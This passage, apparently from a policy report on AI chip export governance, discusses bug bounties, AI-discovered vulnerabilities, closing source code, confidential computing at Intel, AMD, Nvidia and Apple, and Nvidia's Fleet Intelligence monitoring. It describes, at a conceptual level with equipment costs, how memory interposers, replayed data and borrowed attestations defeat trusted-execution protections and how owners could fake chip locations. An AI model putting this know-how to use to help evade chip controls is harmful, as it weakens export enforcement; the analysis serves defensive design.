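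A smuggler with 500 restricted AI chips worth $15 million could pay 5% of their value, or $750,000, for a bypass, which is about 37 times Raspberry Pi's prize. At the same rate, a government with 10,000 chips could pay $15 million. Petrie's reference attacker has a budget of about $1 billion for the whole project. Lapsus$ asked $1 million for a way past a limiter on ordinary graphics cards.

A chip maker doesn't need to match these sums. Selling a bypass to a smuggler may be a crime, and the seller can't publish the work or put it on a CV, so many researchers would take much less from the maker. A maker can also afford more than Raspberry Pi offered, since a $1 million prize spread over a million AI chips costs one dollar per chip. A government's own laboratory wouldn't sell its discovery at any price the maker is likely to offer, but a bounty can still help by recruiting other people to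 find the same flaw first.

### When nobody claims the prize

In September 2024, a prize for breaking the RP2350 had gone unclaimed for a month. By the end of December, four entries had won it on the same chip. The lack of a winner in the first month did not mean the chip was secure, and the simplest explanation is that the work took longer than 30 days.

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi's second challenge offered $20,000 for extracting a key from its AES software through a side channel, in this case the chip's power use. The company moved the deadline to 31 December and said that several teams were making progress (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*). After almost six months, nobody had won. The company then turned off one of the main defences, which shuffles the order of operations, and eventually moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*).

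Those six months may mean that the software is good, or that the bounty was, as one reader commented, "way too low to attract those with the skills and the will", and the prize alone can't show which. Turning off a defence is a clever response, because if capable people fail even against the weakened version, the full version probably has some security to spare. Cryptographers do much the same when they attack a cipher with some of its rounds removed. Raspberry Pi also asked to hear from anyone who had found a partial leak. In its own tests, it could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but couldn't narrow down a real key much.

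An unclaimed prize would be some evidence that an AI chip is secure if the maker could show who had tried to break it. At a minimum, a regulator would want to know that several teams with the right equipment had worked for months, that they had the source and enough chips to break, and that the prize at least covered their time. The rules would also have to allow any attack the chip's owner could carry out. FETT's rules excluded physical attacks, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether the hardware could resist a voltage fault. Paying teams for their hours as well as for the flaws they find would make all this easier to establish, because teams that found nothing would have a reason to report what they tried.

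### What AI has found

AI lets a chip maker pay for a search for flaws without waiting for volunteers to respond to a bounty. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in AI usage fees, or as much as five RP2350 prizes. MacDonald and colleagues' AI system also found new flaws in Caliptra and OpenTitan, which many skilled people had already reviewed.

According to It's FOSS, Anthropic's Claude Mythos also found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is the security-conscious operating system that Ozment and Schechter studied. The flaw's long survival there makes the claim that public code gets enough human review look weak, but the developers could patch it once the model found it.

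An AI model found another serious flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and people published working exploits for it. When a researcher in the CHERI group at Cambridge tried the first step of such an attack on CHERI hardware, the hardware's protection against memory errors mitigated the flaw, according to CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*. FETT's testers had attacked the same family of protections six years earlier. A chip can therefore limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, which helps when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The CHERI Alliance suggests that AI searches for kinds of flaw that earlier tools covered poorly, but says it needs more examples to be sure.

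All of these results come from published code. People make confident claims about compiled firmware too, but much less has been measured. A reader of FOSS Force (2026) predicted that AI decompilation, which turns machine code back into something readable, would soon make all software open source for practical purposes. This is plausible, since decompilation was the slow part for people and models can process machine code nonstop. But an attacker first has to get the firmware out of the chip, and if the chip is encrypted or well protected, that can require the kind of hardware attack that Midnight Blue's team avoided.

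AI also leaves people with more findings to judge. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), a software developer who interviewed the head of the scheduling company Cal.com says that AI finds and fixes bugs faster than people can review the changes, and suggests using more AI to review them. That may work for routine bugs but is less certain for security chips, since Caliptra's maintainers agreed only about half the time on whether a finding was real. Attackers can mostly skip this review by trying each finding on a chip they own and keeping the one that works.

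### Closing the source

Cal.com itself had drawn the opposite conclusion a month earlier, in April 2026, when it closed the code of its main product after five years as an open-source company. It did so because AI had made attacks easier and it had customers' data to protect (Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*). It kept a separate open version for hobbyists. Pumfleet said the company would open the code again if the situation changed, according to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026).

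NHS England, which runs England's public health service, followed within weeks. Researchers with access to Mythos had warned NHS England that the model could find "pretty severe" flaws in software used across the health service. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that on 29 April NHS England told staff to make all source code private by default from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases. In its guidance, NHS England said that public code increased the risk of disclosure, particularly given AI models "capable of large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning" (Neowin's *Is this the end*). A source quoted in the same article said that NHS England would remove most repositories "until we're on top of that risk". The OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) classed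 the decision as precautionary, with no harm reported.

Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who found the flaws, said that closing the code "will not improve security", according to Patient Safety Learning. The blog post *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) gives two reasons why. First, other people had already copied the code, and the blogger helped make sure that every repository had a backup, which the licence allows anyone to republish. Second, AI tools can analyse compiled programs and probe websites without the source code.

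The first reason is strong for existing code but weaker for code that later changes. It's FOSS points out that Cal.com had already rewritten its login system and its handling of data, so the public code no longer matched what the company ran. Attackers who studied the old version would learn less each month. It's FOSS was criticizing Cal.com for not having been very open lately, but the same fact means that closing the source could hide code attackers hadn't already seen.

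The second reason is that attackers have less access to Cal.com's software than to an AI chip. Cal.com runs its software on its own servers, so attackers can probe it from outside but don't receive the compiled program. An AI chip's owner has the whole chip, including its firmware and circuits. Secrecy can therefore protect Cal.com's code better than it can protect a chip maker's. The nearest equivalent in chip governance is the software on a regulator's servers, which, under Swire's model, is also the best place for a secret.

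A chip maker also couldn't retreat to secrecy as Cal.com did. Once it has published a circuit and sold a million chips that contain it, making the files private doesn't change those chips. Publishing can't be undone, but the maker can publish more later, which favours releasing a little at a time, starting with the parts that gain most from review.

### Does AI wear away secrecy faster than it helps attackers?

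AI makes open code easier to attack and closed code easier to understand, and the balance depends largely on whether the vendor uses AI too. The table adds AI to the earlier example of a vendor deciding whether to publish its design, where λ is the factor by which secrecy slows the attacker's search. It measures the AI's work in equivalent human hours, and all the figures are invented.

| | Vendor's testing | Outsiders' testing if open | Closing helps if λ is above |
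|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 4 |
| Only outsiders use AI | 10,000 hours | 80,000 hours | 9 |
| The vendor uses AI heavily as well | 210,000 hours | 80,000 hours | About 1.4 |

The worst choice for a vendor is to close its design and not run AI models on it to find flaws. The vendor loses 80,000 hours of testing, and the handicap from secrecy would have to be above 9 to make up for that. Anderson cites only 3 to 5 for software, and AI is probably lowering the handicap. A vendor that runs the models heavily on its own source needs outsiders less, so even a small handicap can justify secrecy on security grounds alone, though a closed design still wouldn't reassure a foreign buyer who suspects the vendor.

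AI seems to make firmware secrecy less effective, but it also removes some of the need for volunteer reviewers. Which effect is larger depends on how low λ has fallen, which a chip maker could measure fairly cheaply. It could give the same model the source code of its firmware in one run and only the compiled version in another, then compare the cost per confirmed flaw. If finding a flaw costs 20% more with the compiled version, secrecy provides almost no protection. If it costs ten times as much, the maker has a reason to keep the source private for a while.

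A model can read RTL if somebody gives it the files, and it can simulate faults in published boot code to suggest where an attack might work, but it can't photograph a chip or fire a laser. An attacker without the design still has to pay for laboratory work, so λ should fall more slowly for circuits and physical defences than for firmware. Publishing detailed RTL would save the attacker some of that work, and AI makes those files more useful than they were when only a few specialists could read them.

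### When the flaw is in silicon

A flaw that an AI model finds in the permanent circuits of a shipped AI chip will probably stay there for as long as the chip is used. OpenBSD's developers could patch a 27-year-old flaw because it was in software, but fixing permanent circuits requires making new chips. Raspberry Pi needed about six months to do this for a one-dollar chip on an older manufacturing process, where changes to the wiring were enough. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that adding new hardware features to all the leading designs would take one to four years.

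A chip also has to withstand attacks found with AI models that don't exist when its maker finishes the design. Reviewers can search the RTL with the best model available that year, but attackers can search it again with each new model for the rest of the chip's life. The maker can check its firmware with each new model before attackers do and send out a fix, but it can't send out a fix for flaws in the silicon.

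Heavy spending on review before manufacture therefore makes more sense for chips than for most software. A maker could run several AI models on the RTL and boot code, pay people to judge the findings, and offer a large bounty on early test chips while it can still change the wiring. It could also put as little as possible into permanent circuits, perhaps only the root of trust and a short signature check, and leave the rest to replaceable firmware. Reviewers could then examine the permanent part almost line by line. Even a short program deserves such close review, since three of the RP2350's five flaws were in permanent boot code.

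## Confidential computing at Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Apple

Confidential computing, which is already on sale, provides much of what a governance mechanism needs. It lets a customer rent a computer without trusting the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory, keeps the machine's administrators from accessing it, and signs an attestation so that the customer can check remotely what is running. A regulator, like the customer, wants reliable information from a machine that somebody else controls.

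Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP is similar to TDX. Nvidia extended confidential computing to GPUs with the H100, but its version works only alongside TDX or SEV-SNP on the server's CPU. Apple uses its own chips in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its customers' devices.

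### From a key in the chip to a verdict

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced how an H100 proves its identity and firmware:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU's fuses and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then mixes its fused secret with hashes of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for that key with the first one.
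3. A verifier in the customer's virtual machine collects the five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of the others has been revoked.
4. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
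5. The verifier downloads the approved hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU to work.

The CPU produces an attestation for the virtual machine, separate from the GPU's, and a remote customer has to check both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process for Intel's TDX.

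Nvidia supplies the certificates, the revocation service and the approved hashes, so passing attestation means that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved. That may satisfy a regulator that trusts Nvidia, provided nobody has extracted a key. Nvidia also uses its attestation service in fleet monitoring.

### What each company publishes

| Company | Published | Largely closed | Who has examined it |
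|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Specifications for TDX and memory encryption | Circuits and microcode | Google, with source code before release, and many academics |
| AMD | SEV firmware source for one generation of processors | Circuits and microcode | Google, with source code before publication, and many academics |
| Nvidia | Source of kernel drivers and attestation tools | GPU firmware and part of the CUDA software | Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, from outside |
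| Apple | Compiled software for every release, and some source | Most source code, and circuits | Anyone with a suitable Mac |

Intel documents in great detail how TDX should behave, and its latest specification for the firmware that manages TDX is 221 pages long (Intel, 2026). But it doesn't publish the processor's circuit designs or its microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside the processor. Google's engineers reviewed the first version of TDX with Intel's help and found 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in the pre-release code (Google Project Zero, 2023).

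Outsiders kept finding more attacks on Intel's technology. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, an attack on SGX, in 2023 and two attacks on TDX, TDXdown and Heckler, in 2024. Gu and colleagues cite further TDX attacks from 2025 and 2026. Intel now plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Anyone can read the TDX specification and buy a server, so somebody who breaks TDX is likely to say so. The long list of attacks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Intel's technology is worse than its rivals'. A shorter list for Nvidia's GPUs might only mean that fewer people have been able to study them.

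### AMD's source release

Google's security teams spent several months with AMD's engineers examining the small security processor that manages SEV, and AMD gave them access to its source code. They found 19 vulnerabilities, which AMD fixed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) lists the findings, which include the reuse of a storage key and a way for a deactivated virtual machine to reveal its launch secrets. Publishing the report let customers see what the reviewers had found, which buyers of certified security chips usually can't.

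In August 2023 AMD (2023) published the source of the SEV firmware for its fourth-generation server processors. Anyone may read it, but ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License* classes the licence as "Free Restricted". An outside researcher later reported two flaws in SEV firmware, one of which could expose leftover data from other customers' virtual machines (AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*). It isn't clear whether the published source helped the researcher find them.

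There seems to be no public confirmation that customers can rebuild the firmware from this source and get exactly the file AMD ships. They would need the same compiler and settings as AMD, and would have to exclude AMD's signature from the comparison. AMD labels the source as matching version 1.55.25 but has published no packaged releases alongside it. Attestation doesn't confirm the match either. Google Cloud customers can read the SEV firmware and microcode version numbers in an attestation report, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, but a version number doesn't link the running file to the published source.

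The source release also left out the microcode, where Google found a flaw. AMD's signature check for microcode updates used an insecure hash, so an attacker who controlled the server could load malicious microcode and remove SEV's protection. AMD rated the flaw high-severity and released a fix, which customers can confirm is installed through attestation. A cryptographer who read a one-page description of the check would probably have objected to the hash. Publishing such a description before manufacture might have done more good than publishing all of the SEV firmware afterwards.

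Encryption does not reliably keep microcode secret either. *SKYFALL*, an attack that an owner can run from software on the server, recovers decrypted microcode updates from AMD processors and data from protected virtual machines.

### What outsiders couldn't check at Nvidia

Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but no documentation of the GPU's internal security processors beyond their names in diagrams. They pieced the design together from patents, a conference talk, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and the messages that the open drivers exchange with the GPU. The talk and the patents assigned attestation to different internal processors, and the researchers couldn't determine which was right because the firmware is closed.

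Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier that is supposed to stop a server's administrators from reaching the GPU's control registers. They made more than four million reads across the registers' address range. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia has not published what each register does, so they couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous, and they asked Nvidia to explain them.

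The researchers found some leakage or weakness in five of the six paths that carry data between the virtual machine and the GPU, though two of the five posed little risk. On one path, Nvidia encrypts commands but not the queue information around them, so an attacker might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The sixth path belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and carries customers' data, model weights and programs. The CUDA software that handles this path is closed-source, so the researchers could offer only "reasoned speculation" about how Nvidia protects it.

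Because only part of the code was public, the reviewers found problems in the driver code they could read but could not assess the most valuable path. A usage meter or licence check in an Nvidia GPU would probably sit in the closed firmware, where outsiders could confirm that Nvidia had signed the code but not what it did.

### Apple's public log

Apple publishes the compiled software for every Private Cloud Compute release, but source code for only a few components. The compiled software includes the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in unencrypted form, which is a first for any Apple platform, according to a copy of Apple's 2024 announcement on ComputerBase. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has published source for the code that checks attestations and the code on a customer's device that enforces the public log, under a licence that permits only analysis.

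The log is a public list of software releases. Apple can add entries but can't remove any without being detected. Before sending data, a customer's device checks the server's attestation against the log, and it sends nothing if the server is running unlisted software. Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, so about ten hashes are enough to prove that a particular release is in a list of 1,000. Anyone can also check that today's log extends yesterday's.

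Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each software release, running it on a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory, and modifying it to see how it behaves. The Stack reported that Apple pays up to $1 million for serious flaws. That is 50 times the largest prize for breaking the RP2350. But researchers run the software on a Mac rather than on Apple's servers, so they can't use these tools to test how well the servers resist physical attack.

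A log like this would suit the firmware of a governance mechanism. The chip maker would publish each compiled release, and the regulator would accept attestations only for releases in the log. This has three advantages:

- The maker couldn't give one country's chips special firmware without either listing it publicly or having those chips fail the check.
- A government couldn't secretly change the rules through an update, which was Froomkin's complaint about Clipper.
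- Development firmware that leaked, like Nvidia's driver of March 2021, would fail the regulator's check even though the maker had signed it. The chip might still run it, however.

Publishing compiled firmware reveals less than publishing its source code. The chip's owner usually receives the compiled firmware anyway, so publishing it mainly helps outside reviewers who don't own the chip. If the firmware ships encrypted, publishing an unencrypted copy also helps owners, who would otherwise have to extract it.

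However, the log only proves that everyone can see the same file. Someone still has to check that file for hidden functions. A forged attestation can also name any release in the log, so the arrangement depends on attestation keys staying inside the chips.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that let a server's owner defeat these protections cheaply. All three used interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. A related attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

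| Attack | Equipment cost | Protection affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads or alters protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Forges attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia | Extracts Intel attestation keys and passes Nvidia's check without protection |
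| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Alters protected memory and forges TDX attestations |

The first two attacks work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and the others work on the current type, DDR5. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, gave the cost of that attack, and Keysight estimated that the equipment for the first two costs between $50 and $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. A security evaluation that relied on the old price would have badly overrated the security of these processors.

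TEE.fail and WireTap exploit the fact that server processors encrypt the same data identically each time they write it to the same memory address. Someone who can watch the memory connection can recognise repeated encrypted values and gradually work out the data they represent. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover a key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false attestations for any CPU.

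*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness. The processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version, so an attacker can make the processor accept old data as new. The researchers used this to make a virtual machine under their control pass as a trusted one.

### Borrowed attestations

Chuang and colleagues got around Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Nvidia's attestation report wasn't tied to the virtual machine that presented it, so they could take a valid report from a GPU in another computer and present it as their own. Combined with a forged Intel attestation, the report convinced users that a GPU was protecting their work when it wasn't. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the researchers said they didn't even need to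 own a GPU.

Nvidia could probably make attestation reports harder to borrow by tying each one to a single virtual machine, but the general problem is hard to solve. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine attestation from another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

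Unlike a cloud customer, who accepts any genuine GPU, a regulator could keep a register of chips and expect a separate report from each. An owner with 10,000 registered chips then couldn't use one borrowed report to account for all of them. But if the report is supposed to describe a workload, the owner could still produce it on an idle chip while the real work ran elsewhere, unless the chip itself measures the work and signs the result.

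### "Out of scope"

AMD and Intel didn't dispute that the attacks worked. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation because physical attacks are "out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls and protections such as TDX together reduce the risk to its GPUs.

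There is a practical reason for this. Intel first offered SGX on personal computers, where it protected at most 256 megabytes of memory and could use stronger encryption that never encrypts the same data the same way twice, but servers need to protect a terabyte or more. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks would significantly raise customers' costs. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption in existing CPUs. AMD did release fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*), presumably because an update could address that one.

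Customers could easily have missed the exclusion of physical attacks. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations made similarly confusing or false statements. HD Moore, a security researcher, told him it was surprising that Intel and AMD excluded physical access "when it's the entire point".

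### Did openness matter?

Openness made little difference to whether these attacks were possible. Intel (2022) named the encryption mode in a public paper three years before TEE.fail and noted that it was typically used for storage devices. Any cryptographer could have worked out from this that repeated data would look the same once encrypted. Secrecy would have gained Intel very little, because anyone watching the memory connection can see the repeats. The researchers succeeded even though they had to work out undocumented details, such as which memory module held which address.

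Publication didn't lead to a repair either. Intel already knew about this weakness and had accepted it to save cost, whereas the case for openness depends on designers missing flaws and fixing the ones that reviewers report. AMD's published firmware source was irrelevant because the weakness was in the encryption hardware.

Publication could have warned customers. Intel (2026), a technical paper first issued in November 2025 and revised the following April, includes a table of what Intel's memory protection covers. It shows that neither mode of TDX prevents a physical attacker from replaying old data, and that the default mode doesn't prevent alteration either. DDRop exploited the lack of replay protection five months after the revision. A regulator who had read the table would have known not to rely on TDX against a server's owner. For warning customers, one page on what a design doesn't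 protect against may be more useful than thousands of lines of source code.

De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before releasing the board design, firmware and attack code. The release lets others check the result, but it also saves later attackers the work of developing the equipment, and the hardware they would attack is already in use.

### When the owner is the suspect

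Excluding physical attacks is defensible for an ordinary cloud. A large provider has guards, locked rooms and a reputation to lose, and an attacker would need to bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a government might still compel the provider to cooperate.

In AI chip governance, the suspected cheat owns the data center and employs its guards, so it doesn't need to sneak an interposer in and can use equipment of any size. It also controls the server's operating system, as the attacks require. With eight GPUs per server, 10,000 AI chips need 1,250 servers. A DDRop board for each server would cost about $199,000 in parts, less than 0.1% of the $300 million the chips might cost. The owner might need fewer boards, because it could use a key extracted from one server to sign for others until the regulator notices the duplicates.

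*Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge AMD attestations using only the server's software. The attack diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. A regulator has to assume that a suspected owner will try this, even if a cloud customer can hope that the provider's administrators won't.

Chuang and colleagues report that services that relied on attestation are now adding checks that a server is in a trusted cloud, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in secure locations. A regulator could do the same for data centres that it inspects. For data centres it doesn't inspect, this approach is circular, because attestation was supposed to remove the need to trust the site.

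A governance mechanism could avoid this weakness because it has little data to protect. Intel's cost problem comes from protecting a terabyte of customers' data, whereas a meter's totals, a licence allowance and a few keys would fit inside the chip and never cross an exposed memory connection. GPU memory is also harder to reach than server memory because it sits in the same package as the processor. The mechanism's security should not depend on a separate CPU.

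Nvidia's threat model also excludes attacks on the chip package. Gu and colleagues explain that opening a GPU to probe its memory is difficult and likely to destroy it. This protects a cloud customer fairly well, since the attacker needs that customer's GPU to keep working. But an owner with 10,000 chips could ruin ten while learning how to probe the memory, at a cost of $300,000. This is one reason some proposals add a secure enclosure around the chip.

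## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: a published agent on closed firmware

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool for monitoring the health of GPUs, and Nvidia is now making it part of export control. Customers install a program called an agent on their servers, and it sends data about the GPUs to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, but the best evidence the agent sends comes from the chips' firmware, which Nvidia keeps closed.

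### From a denial to a requirement

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted a China analyst, Paul Triolo, who was sceptical because the regulator gave so little detail.

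Nvidia answered in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the post in which it cited Clipper as a warning. It called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Nvidia also said that secure products need "independent validation", but it didn't name anyone who had validated its own.

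Four months later, Nvidia announced software of the kind it had defended. Nvidia called it "an opt-in, customer-installed service", promised to publish the agent's code, and repeated that its GPUs contain no hardware for tracking. The announcement was about saving power and spotting faulty parts. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers don't have to opt in.

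Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence free to all customers in 2026. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud.

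Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). By 4 December, Nvidia itself was saying that chips' identities and locations should be verifiable (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning*, 2026).

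The new requirement doesn't seem to change the chips. Customers still install the agent and can still remove it, but for neoclouds abroad it is no longer optional in the sense Nvidia meant in 2025. Nvidia's description of the requirement gives no start date and no penalty for a company that stops reporting. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes no objection from a sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, who said his company would happily promise to use the tool if this helped those customers get approval to buy GPUs.

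### What the agent collects

The agent's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. According to the notes to a March 2026 version (Nvidia, 2026), the agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes. It also reads the server's processor, disk and network activity, along with details of the drivers and other software. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and changes nothing. The service keeps the data for a year unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

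The list doesn't include customers' files or models. But a year of power and utilisation readings from thousands of GPUs would show roughly when a company started a large training run and how long it lasted. For a neocloud, these would be its tenants' training runs.

Customers can check for themselves what the agent sends. Nvidia's *Usage* describes an offline mode that writes the data to a file instead of sending it, so a customer can inspect the file and compare it with the source code. A customer worried about hidden additions could also compile the agent from the source.

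The location data is much less reliable than the rest. When an operator enrols a server, it can enter a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the service displays whatever zone the agent passes to it, or "Unassigned" if there isn't one. This helps a company keep track of its own machines, but an auditor would have to trust the location entered by the company under audit.

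The service has a separate location field, which Nvidia renamed from "geoLocation" in version 1.9 (Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes). Nvidia doesn't seem to have published how the service fills in this field. If the service uses the server's internet address, an owner could fake the location by routing the connection through another country.

### Which parts are open

The agent gets its routine readings through the GPU driver and a management program called DCGM, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. The integrity check instead uses the attestation from Nvidia's confidential computing, as Nvidia said when it released the tool. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU daily or at the customer's request and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

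| Part | Open or closed | Who could falsify its output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Open | The owner of the server |
| Driver and DCGM | Partly open | The owner of the server |
| GPU firmware, which takes the measurements | Closed | Nvidia, or someone who breaks into the chip |
| Key on the chip | Secret, as it should be | Someone who extracts it |
| Reference values | Available, but derived from closed firmware | Nvidia |
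| Attestation service | Run by Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Compute zone | Visible to the customer | The owner, by entering another place |
| Location field | Method apparently unpublished | Unclear |

Nvidia describes DCGM as one of its open-source tools, but its *RPM Installation* guide requires a version of the package with "proprietary" in its name. Presumably some of DCGM's modules are closed.

Nvidia has mostly opened the parts that run on the customer's server, where the customer could already observe and change them. It still controls the parts that would make the evidence convincing to anyone other than the customer.

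The integrity check is also limited to Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H20, can report their temperature through Fleet Intelligence but can't use it to prove their identity.

### What the published code can't settle

Publishing the agent does little to resolve the dispute over the H20. The Chinese regulator's accusation was about the chip, and a buyer could read all of the agent's code without learning whether the firmware contains a hidden command. A passing integrity check doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the chip runs Nvidia's firmware, which is what a suspicious buyer distrusts.

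Buyers can get some reassurance without seeing any code. Another reader of Schneier's blog, David Leppik, asked how a remote shutdown could work when a GPU relies on its host computer for networking. A buyer who disconnects the server from the internet, or controls all its network traffic, can stop the GPU from reporting its position and block a command sent from abroad. This wouldn't rule out a function that acts on its own, for example after a fixed time or, as Leppik suggested, when the chip processes certain training data.

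To go further, Nvidia would have to let buyers examine the firmware. It could publish compiled firmware in a public log, as Apple does for its AI servers, or show the source to reviewers whom the buyer trusts. Either step would address the accusation more directly than publishing the agent does. Nvidia may have commercial reasons not to do this, but a foreign buyer currently has no good way to check its denial.

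### An owner can rewrite the agent

A neocloud that wants to deceive Nvidia can alter the agent or replace it with a program that sends invented readings. Publishing the code makes this easier, but probably only slightly, because the neocloud controls the server's operating system and could reverse-engineer a closed agent or falsify the readings before they reached it. Security that depended on hiding the agent would fail in much the same way as Nvidia's mining limiter did, and the opponent here would be more capable.

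The design has to assume that the agent sends false data. Such an agent can't produce the chip's signature, so the regulator can still rely on the signed measurements as long as the key stays in the chip. Nvidia describes this signature only for the integrity check, not for the routine readings. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a graph of power use and none to the compute zone.

The signed evidence also has to be fresh. The agent stores an address for obtaining a nonce, a single-use random number like the one in Petrie's licences. If the chip includes the nonce in what it signs, this would stop an owner from reusing an old answer. A fresh signature shows that the chip is switched on and connected to the agent somehow, but not where the chip is.

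### Locating a chip by timing

How long the chip takes to answer can supply the missing evidence. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considered which methods would work against owners who want to give a false location. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and can be spoofed, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. With timing, an owner can delay the chip's answer, but that only makes the chip look further away.

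If the round trip takes *t* and the chip needs at least *s* to sign its answer, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

d = c(t − s)/2,

where c is the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of this speed, but a regulator should use the full speed in case the owner has a faster link.

If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, a server there could rule out the island of Hainan, in southern China, by accepting only answers that arrive within 10 milliseconds. Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, not counting signing. Bangkok is about 830 kilometres from the nearest part of China, which lowers the limit to about 5.5 milliseconds. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the border, so a server there would have to require answers within one millisecond, and might reject chips that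 are in Hanoi but on a slow network.

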